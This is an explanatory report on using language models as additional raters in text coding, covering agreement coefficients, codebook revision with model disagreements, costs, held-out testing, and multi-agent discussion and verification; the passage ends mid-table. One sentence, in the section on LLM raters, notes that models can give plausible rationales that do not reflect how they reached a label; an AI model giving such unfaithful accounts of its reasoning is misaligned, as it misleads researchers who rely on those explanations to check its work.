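# LLM Agents as Additional Raters in Text Coding: Fast Iteration, Agreement with Humans and Correlated Errors

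## What coding is, and what agreement between raters shows

In this report, coding means assigning labels from a fixed scheme to pieces of text or other records so that researchers can count and compare them. It is the basic procedure of content analysis, a branch of social research in which trained people label material such as newspaper articles, interviews and broadcasts. In the past few years, researchers have also given this task to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can label in minutes what would take a person days, so a team can add one or even ten raters at little cost. The value of these extra raters depends on what agreement between raters shows, and most tools for assessing that were developed when all raters were human.

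### Items, codes and codebooks

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed a minor or put one at risk, and coded each by type of harm. Each incident is an item. The codes are the labels given to items, such as "Physical & Health" and "Autonomy", with narrower types such as "loss of life" beneath them. The codebook defines the codes and gives rules for borderline cases, and a rater is any person or model that applies it.

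The hard part of coding is deciding borderline cases. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues filed the incident under Autonomy, not Physical & Health, because the student lost his liberty but suffered no bodily injury. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Jiao and colleagues filed that incident under Representation, Dignity & Social Identity, because the harm came from how the images depicted the girls to others, not from anything the girls did with the app. A sensible reader could defend a different category in either case, and without a written rule two such readers would probably disagree.

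A single-label scheme gives each item exactly one code. Jiao and colleagues apply several such schemes to every incident, coding one harm to the individual child, one harm to the wider population, and one primary failure mode, meaning the mechanism most directly involved. A multi-label scheme lets a rater attach as many codes as apply. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI harms, has 129 labels on a sample of 60 posts. Both kinds of scheme need a code for items that fit no other code. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which sorts 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk, has an "out of scope" code for real harms that are not flaws in a language model, such as a biased hiring tool.

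### Why researchers ask for a second rater

If one person codes all the incidents, nobody can tell how much the results depend on that person. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) argue that conclusions from coded data deserve trust only after the researcher has demonstrated reliability, the extent to which raters reproduce one another's labels. Two members of Jiao's team therefore coded the incidents separately, and the team measured their agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents before the two resolved their disagreements.

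*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), the standard survey of the subject, points out that when raters confer or decide by majority vote, their labels cannot be used to measure reproducibility. Artstein and Poesio are also wary of using long-standing collaborators as raters, because they may agree on the basis of knowing what the research is for, and a stranger with only the codebook could not repeat their work.

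Validity, meaning whether the labels capture what the codebook is meant to measure, is separate from agreement. Two raters may agree because both are right or because both misread a rule in the same way. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three language models judged the same conversations against written definitions of harm. The majority of the people and the majority of the models disagreed about intent in 91 cases. Inspection showed that some of the human annotators had treated a multi-label task as a single-label one. For example, they filed a conversation under Financial Harm when they were supposed to judge whether it met the definition of Non-Violent Crime. People who share that misunderstanding will agree closely with one another. The three models were unanimous more often than the three people,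 but this too shows only that the models read the definitions alike.

Poor agreement means that either some rater is wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. When agreement is good, the raters may still have made the same mistakes on the same items (correlated errors).

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 incident reports describes psychological harm. The counts come from a worked example in Artstein and Poesio that used a different question.

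| | Rater A: yes | Rater A: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: yes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 reports, or 70%. Some of that is luck. Two people who toss coins between two codes agree half the time, and with three equally likely codes a third of the time, so percent agreement favours schemes with few codes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

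κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, meaning how often the raters would agree if each used the codes at their own usual rate but their choices were unrelated. Rater A answers yes 30% of the time and rater B 40%, so by chance both answer yes in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of cases and both answer no in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which gives Aₑ = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, so the raters achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce.

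Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from all those the raters assigned. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two raters answer yes or no on ten items and differ on four, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 answers are 14 noes and 6 yeses, and the probability that two answers drawn from these differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095, so although the raters agreed on 60% of the items, they did barely better than chance.

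For the table of 100 reports, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348, and the gap is usually about that small in practice. The two differ because kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, while alpha uses the frequencies pooled across raters. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or a close relative for testing reliability, because the researcher wants to know how reliable the coding procedure is, regardless of who applies it. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, whereas Cohen's original kappa is for two raters.

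### Ordered codes and sets of codes

Both coefficients, in the forms above, treat every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for a severity scale. Suppose two raters grade 100 incidents as minor, moderate or severe. They agree on 88. In six cases one chooses severe and the other minor, and in another six one chooses severe and the other moderate. (The counts are again from Artstein and Poesio, who use other categories.) Plain kappa is 0.80. Weighted kappa weights each disagreement by its distance on the scale and computes 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ from the weighted disagreements. If a one-step difference counts half as much as a two-step difference, the result is 0.82, and if it counts a quarter as much, 0.83. Alpha can also use distances. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four raters, alpha is 0.743 when the categories are treated as unordered names and 0.815 when the same data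 are treated as ranks. Because the choice of weights changes the result, a researcher should fix the weights before seeing the results, and report them.

Jaccard similarity gives credit for partial overlap in multi-label coding. It is the number of codes that both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one rater marks a report as privacy harm and psychological harm, and the other marks those two plus misinformation, the similarity is 2/3, whereas an all-or-nothing comparison would count a disagreement. Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance, but one minus the similarity can serve as the distance in alpha. MASI, another distance, is more lenient when one rater's set contains the other's, and would give this pair a distance of 1/9 instead of Jaccard's 1/3. Artstein and Poesio warn that alpha then varies with the distance chosen, which makes any single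 value hard to interpret.

Treating each code as its own yes-or-no question and computing a coefficient for each is often more informative, because an average over the codes can hide one with low agreement. Artstein and Poesio cite a 1997 experiment in which raters labelled the function of each utterance in a dialogue. Agreement was 0.76 for answers and 0.15 for utterances that committed the speaker to a future action.

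### What happens when a code is rare

Many codes that matter in incident research, such as loss of life, apply to few items, so two raters will usually reach high percent agreement on them by chance alone. If each rater applies such a code to a random 5% of items, they will agree on 90.5% of items on average.

The table below has three constructed cases, each with 100 reports and each with 96% agreement.

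| Case | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rare code | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Rare code, A never uses it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

In the second row, kappa falls to 0.31 because chance agreement alone is already 0.94. Each rater found three instances of the rare code, and only one of these was found by both. For rare codes, kappa is close to the proportion of each rater's instances that the other also found, which here is one in three.

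Some statisticians regard this as a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox and favour a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, AC1. It has the same form as kappa with a different term for chance, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* writes out as

Aₑ = (1 / (Q − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

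where Q is the number of codes and πₖ the average share of labels that went to code k. With two codes this term cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one code comes to dominate. In the second row it is 0.06, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. The choice makes a difference with real data. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, found a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same pair of raters diagnosing the same personality disorder.

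Artstein and Poesio disagree, arguing that reliability is the ability to tell categories apart, and that raters can agree often without this ability when one category is very common. The third row of the table supports them, because AC1 is 0.96 even though the raters never agreed that the rare code applied. AC1 is a fair summary of how stable the labels are overall, but kappa is more informative for a researcher who cares about the rare code, and the four counts used to calculate it are more informative still.

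### How much agreement is enough

Under Krippendorff's customary standard, firm conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 allow tentative ones. Medical researchers more often use a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on their scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's standard. These thresholds are conventions that nobody derived from the consequences of a wrong label, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Krippendorff offered the 0.67 threshold very cautiously and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

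The thresholds also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider the Landis and Koch labels inappropriate for AC1. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two researchers judged whether a model had labelled Reddit posts correctly, and reached 71.7% agreement and an AC1 of 0.645. That AC1 can't be read as just short of Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67, which is for alpha. The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguous posts and the blurred boundaries of the harms.

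Jiao and colleagues use the conventions sensibly. Their raters reached an alpha of 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, and a kappa of 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on incidents whose harm could not be confirmed from the reports. They therefore treat every finding about failure modes as provisional. They also name the boundaries that caused disagreement, such as the one between improper and malicious use, which is more useful than the coefficient for improving the codebook.

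### A language model as a rater

An LLM rater receives the codebook and an item as text and returns a label. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, call it a "synthetic coder", an instrument that applies the researcher's criteria and has no authority of its own. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software normally draws the label at random according to those probabilities. Another label may therefore have been almost as likely, which the returned label alone doesn't show.

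Many researchers also ask the model to give a reason for each label. In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) coded interviews about experiences with the arts and required a rationale with every label so they could check how the model was applying their definitions. The rationale is useful as an argument about how to code the item, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached the label because, as Camuffo and colleagues note, models can produce plausible reasoning that does not reflect their decision process and sometimes contradicts the label.

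A researcher can get several labels for one item from LLMs in three ways, and agreement means something different in each.

**Repeated runs of one model with one prompt** are like one person coding the same items again, and they reveal random variation. Jiang and colleagues ran their final prompt three times on 100 interview segments and got nearly the same F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms (0.818, 0.833 and 0.826). *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model classify each AI incident three times and kept only the categories that appeared at least twice. However, repeated runs cannot expose a systematic error. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 13 models which of two passages better matched a given literary style. The models chose the AI-written passage 29.8% of the time when the labels correctly stated which passage was AI-written, and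 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped. The bias was the same with random sampling switched off.

**Running several prompts on one model** tests how much the result depends on wording. Camuffo and colleagues asked models which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Restructuring the question's clauses without changing its meaning shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted them by about 3. Their largest shift, 85 points, came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder, but that arguably changes the question. If answers are stable across prompts, the phrasing is less of a concern, but every answer still comes from the same model.

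**Several models** come closest to a second human rater, because their developers trained them separately and they may not share the same quirks. In the business-plan test, one model chose plan A every time and another only 15% of the time. Two Google models agreed on 75% of their answers but had a kappa of 0.00, because one of them never varied its label. All six models judged the same pair of plans repeatedly, which Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge is a poor setting for kappa. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the experiment shows that the result of a single-model study can depend on the choice of model. The OWASP analysis guards against this with a vote among three models, including Qwen 235B and DeepSeek V3. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes where a second person would not.

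## Revising a codebook with LLM raters

Even if several models share some mistakes, their errors and disagreements can show where a codebook is unclear. People who code together settle many distinctions in training and meetings without writing them down, but a model has only the written text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits, with codes for claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. Coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model's errors with such a codebook may therefore come from the written rules.

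The first studies of LLM raters mainly tested whether a model could do a human coder's job. In 2023 Robert Chew and colleagues proposed "LLM-assisted content analysis", in which a model applies a codebook and people check its labels. In the same year Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT matched human reference labels more often than crowd workers did (people paid online for small tasks). Both teams used models that are now several generations old. More recent work also uses models to improve the codebook, by repeatedly coding texts, reading the disagreements and rewriting the codebook.

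### From a draft to a list of disagreements

The loop starts when researchers apply a draft codebook by hand to a small sample. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend a simple random sample, which shows how often the codebook gives a clear answer on ordinary texts.

Next, several models code a further batch. Like human raters, the models should not confer before labelling. They should also come from different companies, because *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that labels varied much more between companies' models than between models from one company. Asking a model to imitate a particular expert changed little.

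He and colleagues worked with transcripts of online mathematics tutoring, in which each thing a tutor says gets one of 30 labels. Six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 of these utterances, and the team scored each utterance by how widely the models' answers were spread:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share of them that chose code c. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. With six models, a five-to-one split gives 0.25 and a three-to-three split gives 0.39.

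High disagreement scores did point to harder labels. On the ten labels with the most disagreement, the models' combined answers had an F1 of only 0.30 against the experts' coding, compared with 0.66 on the ten with the least. But 0.66 is still not very high, so the models made many mistakes even where they mostly agreed. An item that every model gets wrong in the same way never appears on a list of disagreements, so researchers also need to read some unanimous items. A random hand-coded sample will contain some.

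### Deciding what to revise

A disagreement is not always a reason to change the codebook. Tai and Li read five to ten items for each recurring type of error and sort them by cause:

- If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made a mistake and the codebook stays as it is.
- If the rule clearly supports the model's answer, or if similar items have different reference labels, the researchers should re-examine the reference labels.
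- If the rule is incomplete or contradicts itself, and the researchers can repair it by spelling out what they already meant, they revise it.
- If they could settle the case only by deciding afresh what the concept covers, they record it as a question of substance and leave the wording alone.

Tai and Li applied this procedure to a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. A Llama model did worst on the code "Other", mislabeling 30% of the reports in that category as "Assassination". The codebook counted a body with bullet wounds as an assassination even if nothing in the report suggested that the killers had singled out the victim. Tai and Li changed the rule to require some sign that the victim was targeted. They also rewrote "Other", which the original codebook had defined mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else.

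They left a second weak code unchanged. The model found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, but the reference labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, so no rewording of the code could have matched both.

He and colleagues tried several ways of rewriting the rules that needed work, together with the two education experts who had designed the tutoring codebook. In the first four revisions below, a model wrote the new text, with different kinds of help from the experts. The six models then applied each version to 4,032 other utterances, and the team compared the results with labels the experts had agreed on.

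| Revision | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (early codebook) | – | 53.4% |
| Model revises alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revisions | 0.9 | 53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 | 60.5% |
| Experts label disputed items and give reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts revise by themselves over six months | about 300 | 57.8% |

When the team tried several versions of a method with the experts, the table shows the best one. A model working alone brought no improvement, probably because it could only guess which side of a boundary the experts would put a case on. Having experts edit its guesses was hardly better. The experts helped most when they labeled 120 disputed utterances between them, without seeing the models' answers, and explained each choice.

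The experts had already spent 300 hours learning the material before they did the three hours of work, so the last two rows do not show that three hours can replace 300. He and colleagues also say that the two figures are not directly comparable. The experts tried the three methods in a fixed order, with the most successful one last, so practice may have contributed to its success. Still, the study is good evidence that experts should spend their time on disputed cases rather than on editing a model's prose.

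After a revision, the models code a new batch, because recoding the old items would test the new wording only on the cases that prompted it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest repeating this until clearer instructions no longer settle the remaining disagreements. There will always be some disagreements because some texts support two readings.

### What a round costs

Suppose a round has 500 items of about 375 words each, and the codebook has 3,000 words. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so each request contains about 500 tokens for the item and 4,000 for the codebook. Suppose also that the model's answer, including its reason and any hidden reasoning, takes another 500 tokens. Over the round, each model takes in 2.25 million tokens and produces 0.25 million.

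The table applies the late-2026 prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One round | One round, batch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $28 | $14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $35 | $17.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $7 | $3.50 |
| Total | | | $70 | $35 |

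The third model should come from a third company. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch jobs, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's can take up to 24 hours. That is too slow for a team that wants to revise its codebook several times a week, though it hardly matters for the final run. Caching saves money without the wait because the codebook is the same in every request. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.2 has recently processed, which would reduce that model's cost from $28 to about $12.

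Two human raters taking two minutes per item would need about 17 hours each. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, they would cost about $830 per round, roughly twelve times as much as the three models at full price.

The difference in time is larger. He and colleagues mention a project on Chinese government documents in which three experts spent three months refining a codebook. Each week they labelled about 500 paragraphs, compared their labels and revised the codebook. If a model takes ten seconds per item and the team sends 20 requests at once, 500 items take about four minutes. Reading the disputed items then takes most of the time. The tutoring experts needed almost three minutes for each disputed utterance, so 60 of them took almost three hours. A team can therefore complete a round in a day instead of a week, but faster or cheaper models would not shorten it much further.

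### Does clearer wording raise agreement?

Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task from a larger comparison of humans and models. The texts were 100 passages from American foreign-policy memos and meetings during Cold War crises, and coders had to decide whether each was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The three authors coded the passages separately, using a codebook they had put together from a published article, and their alpha was only about 0.27.

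One of the three then wrote a fuller codebook. It lists three kinds of political content, such as an adversary's willingness to keep fighting. It also gives guidance for passages that mix political and military matters and includes four sample passages. When the three recoded the same 100 passages, alpha rose to about 0.64.

Thirteen models also coded the passages with both versions of the codebook. Most of the recent ones moved closer to the human labels with the revised version, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the longer instructions were too complex for them. Such models harm the revision process because their errors look like ambiguity in the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree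 with one another.

Familiarity may explain part of the rise among the humans, because they had seen the passages before and one of them had written the new rules. The models had no memory of the first attempt, but their scores also depend on those human labels, which had become more consistent. The crowd workers in the same study are a better test, because the team assigned each of them at random to one task and one version of the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues report that the clearer codebook improved the crowd workers' coding too. However, the experiment covers only one task, and an alpha of 0.64 is still below Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions.

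### Overfitting and the held-out sample

If a team keeps rewording a codebook until models do well on certain items, the wording may overfit, meaning that it suits those items better than others. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study whose small sample made overfitting hard to avoid. The tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In the pilot, two reviewers separately classified ten incidents under five taxonomies: severity of harm, risk level under the European Union's AI Act, cause, domain of risk and subdomain. They then discussed their differences and produced consensus labels.

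The team compared eight models with this consensus and used the reviewers' agreement before discussion as the human baseline. That baseline was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act. Several models matched it on severity, cause and domain with the original prompt. On the AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their AI Act ratings, paying particular attention to ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. The team tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

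But these were still the same ten incidents. On a taxonomy with one label per incident, a single changed label moves the score by ten percentage points, as MIT points out. Choosing the best of several prompts on so few items also rewards luck. Suppose that six prompts are equally good, and that each gives the right label for 80% of incidents in the long run. If their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one of them would get all ten right is

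1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁶ ≈ 0.49

Real prompts produce many of the same errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. MIT's result shows that better wording can correct known errors, but the clarifications came from errors on these same incidents. They may settle few other cases, and performance on new incidents could well be lower. The team plans a study with more incidents. Because it developed the prompts on the pilot sample, it will also hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents to check performance as it updates the tracker.

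*A Methodological Guide* recommends dividing the human-labelled items into three parts from the start. Researchers use 10–20% to explore, reading errors and rewriting the prompt as often as they like. They use 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidate prompts and choose one. They use the remaining 20–30% only once, to measure the performance they will report. The split is needed even though the model is not trained on the labelled items, because researchers can overfit the prompt to the items they use to revise and choose it.

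With 300 labelled items, the three parts might have 50, 170 and 80 items. A score of 80% on the last part would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a convincing test needs more labelled items than many teams expect.

In Tai and Li's work on the Pakistan codebook, the revision raised F1 for "Other" from 0.40 to 0.57 on the 573 reports that they used to diagnose the problems, a gain of 0.17. On 1,045 held-out reports, the gain was only 0.11, from 0.43 to 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain runs from 0.03 to 0.19, which includes 0.17, so chance could explain the difference between the two gains. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the revision also helped on new reports.

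Tai and Li fixed their list of revisions before they looked at any held-out result. The codebook has to be frozen first because if a team reads its held-out errors and then revises again, those items become development items and the team needs fresh ones for the next test.

### Coding the full set

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, used a frozen codebook to code 17,407 messages from 1,740 conversations with 214 chatbots, which 87 educators had built during an online course. The codebook had 29 codes, covering the instructions the educators wrote, how they tested their chatbots, and the individual messages. Before freezing it, two of the researchers separately coded a random 10% sample, resolved their disagreements, and added, merged or dropped codes.

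Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded everything and had to quote the phrase that justified each code. Before the full run, the team had it code the 10% sample three times and noted which codes changed between identical runs. Afterwards, one person checked 10% of the model's labels, with extra examples of rare and unstable codes.

Kappa between this person and the model was 0.80 and 0.85 for the two groups of codes about instructions, and 0.89 for the codes about testing. These figures are close to or above the agreement between the two researchers on the first sample. For individual messages, kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.89 between the researchers.

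The lower figure is a concern because one of the study's main findings depends on the message codes. Xiao and colleagues report that educators had not tested 74% of the misuse that users later attempted, such as trying to get the bot to write an assignment. The 74% represents 17 of 23 pairings of a chatbot with a type of misuse, and one wrongly coded message could add or remove a pairing. The kappa of 0.71 also pools the codes for users' messages with those for the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't show how well the model recognised misuse. A second model would have cost little, and the human checker could have reviewed the messages on which the two models disagreed.

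### Drifting away from the concept

A held-out sample protects against wording that suits only particular items, but the revised wording may still be easy for models to apply consistently while failing to capture the concept. Suppose a codebook has a code for psychological harm, and the models disagree about reports that only imply distress. The team could end the disagreement by applying the code only when a report explicitly mentions distress or a diagnosis. If 100 of 500 reports describe psychological harm but only 40 do so explicitly, every model will find the same 40. Alpha will be close to 1 on both old and new items, but the researchers will have missed 60% of the cases. If people label the held-out items with the revised codebook, they will miss the same cases, so the final test will show close agreement between people and models despite the omissions.

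Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a general tension between reliability and validity. Anyone can repeat a keyword count exactly, but it usually misses part of the concept. A rule that relies more on the reader's judgement leaves more room for disagreement. They also warn against telling raters to answer "no" in all unclear cases, because this can raise agreement while lowering validity.

A revision can help one model and hurt another. When Tai and Li rewrote a definition in the European summit codebook to address the errors of Google's Gemma model, Gemma's held-out F1 for that code rose by 0.044, while Llama's fell by 0.029. Tai and Li therefore take a better held-out score to mean only that the tested model reproduces the reference labels more closely, and they leave it to subject experts to judge whether the new definition is right. A codebook tuned for models may also be harder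 for people to use, according to He and colleagues, who measured only how well models applied their revised versions.

One precaution is to record the reason for every change to the codebook. Tai and Li log the old and new wording, the error that prompted the revision and the effect they expect. A change probably should not be made if the only reason for it is that the models disagreed. Tai and Li also replace the code names with meaningless ones such as "L001" and run the model again, to see how much its answers depend on a code's name rather than its definition.

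The better safeguards involve people. Tai and Li suggest having people independently apply both the old and the new codebook, which would show whether the revision helps human coders too. Researchers can also compare the new labels with labels people assigned before the revision. Nakamura and colleagues did this for the Cold War passages, which the original study's annotators had coded years earlier. Under the revised codebook, the three coders disagreed with those older labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so there was no sign in these 100 passages that the clearer rules had changed what the category meant.

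## When LLM raters discuss or check each other's labels

Researchers who revise a codebook with LLM raters usually have the models label separately and read the disagreements themselves. Some systems have the models handle the disagreements too. Two raters may discuss a label until they agree, a second model call may check a finished label, or a reviewer agent may challenge the codes from an assigned point of view. These designs all imitate practices of human coding teams and require extra model calls.

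### Discussing until the raters agree

Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, built a system that handles one piece of a transcript at a time:

1. Two agents receive the codebook and the text, and each decides separately which codes apply.
2. If their labels differ, the agents read and criticise each other's answers, and may revise their own.
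3. If they still disagree, a third agent reads the text and both answers and makes the final decision.

The texts were 579 segments of online maths tutoring sessions, with eight yes-or-no codes such as greeting, encouragement and guiding feedback (clarifying responses to a student's work). All the agents in a discussion ran on the same model. The team repeated the experiment with six small open models, all far weaker than current ones, and compared the results with those of one agent coding alone.

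They also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and the persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to adopt. They set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1 and used bold, empathetic and balanced personas. They tested three matched and three mixed pairs of personas at each temperature, and these 18 configurations produced over 77,000 coding decisions.

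Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the odds of immediate agreement among the agents by 41% to 93%, depending on the model. Mixed personas made immediate agreement less likely in four of the six models. Agents running on the smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, failed to agree in 21.7% of cases, while those running on DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed.

Neither persona nor temperature reliably improved the final labels. Persona had no significant effect on how often the final labels matched the human ones, and with a higher temperature they matched slightly less often in two models. Discussion itself brought no clear benefit either.

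| Model | One agent: matches with human labels | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| OpenHermes 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 81.6% |

Borchers and colleagues then split the results by model, code, persona and temperature, which gave 432 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, 70 differences were statistically significant, and 65 of these favoured the single agent. The other five came from OpenHermes on the guiding feedback code.

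The percentages in the table look high only because most of the codes are rare. On average, a code applied to about 7.6% of segments, so a rater that never applied any code would have matched the human labels about 92% of the time. No model in the table did that well, so the experiment compares weak raters with one another and may not predict how stronger models would behave.

An example helps explain why discussion achieved so little. Suppose two agents apply a yes-or-no code to 100 segments. They agree on 85, including 10 that they both get wrong, and disagree on 15. They discuss only the 15, so the 10 shared mistakes remain. Exactly one agent is right on each of the 15, so before discussion the two agents average half of them right. Discussion improves on that only if the agents settle on the right answer in more than half of these cases.

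There was little reason to expect that here, because the two agents were the same model with different instructions. The discussions were also poor. Two people read 150 discussions in which OpenHermes had corrected a label for guiding feedback, and found that the agents gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns. One agent claimed that the tutor had asked whether the student remembered what a factor is, but the whole text was "We found them".

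Discussion is also slow. With DeepSeek-R1, the system took about a minute per segment on a data-centre chip, or nearly ten hours for all 579 segments if it handled them one at a time.

### When discussion does help

Other experiments have found larger benefits. *SCALE* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave two GPT-4o agents the personas of social scientists and had them separately label batches of 20 texts. The agents discussed their disagreements for up to three rounds, then revised the codebook together before starting the next batch. Across seven tasks, discussion raised the agents' agreement by 41.1% and their accuracy by 15.4%. In one case, the agents disagreed about whether a tweet asking where to exchange a recalled phone was neutral or negative, and correctly settled on neutral.

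The codebook may explain some of the difference from Borchers's results. Borchers and colleagues used a codebook that other researchers had already refined, so discussion had less to clear up. The agents in SCALE could turn a dispute into a clearer rule and apply it to the next batch. When Zhao and colleagues let human experts intervene on four of the tasks, average accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.87, although an expert who comments on a disputed text may simply supply the answer.

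The datasets in SCALE are small, with 40 to 200 texts each. Agents that discuss also use more model calls than an agent working alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by giving voting and debate ten calls each, on the task of inferring product attributes that a listing only implies. A single GPT-4o answer was right 85.7% of the time, a majority vote 86.7%, and a debate 87.9%. Voting alone achieved nearly half of debate's improvement over a single answer. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites a 2025 study that attributes most of the gains from debate to voting.

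*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) cites earlier work in which eloquent but wrong arguments won and extra rounds of discussion reinforced early mistakes.

### Checking a finished label

A verifier checks a label without discussion. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model first labels an item and gives a short reason. The verifier then receives the item, the codebook, the label and the reason. It compares the label with the definitions and examples, then keeps or replaces it. The verifier is the model that assigned the label in self-verification and a different model in cross-verification.

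Ahtisham and colleagues tested self-verification and cross-verification on 1,881 utterances from 30 online maths tutoring chats. Each utterance got one of 11 labels, such as giving praise, giving a hint or probing the student's thinking. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Claude 3 Sonnet, in three set-ups where a model checked its own labels and six where it checked another model's.

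| Procedure | Mean kappa with the reference labels |
|---|---|
| No verification | 0.32 |
| Self-verification | 0.64 |
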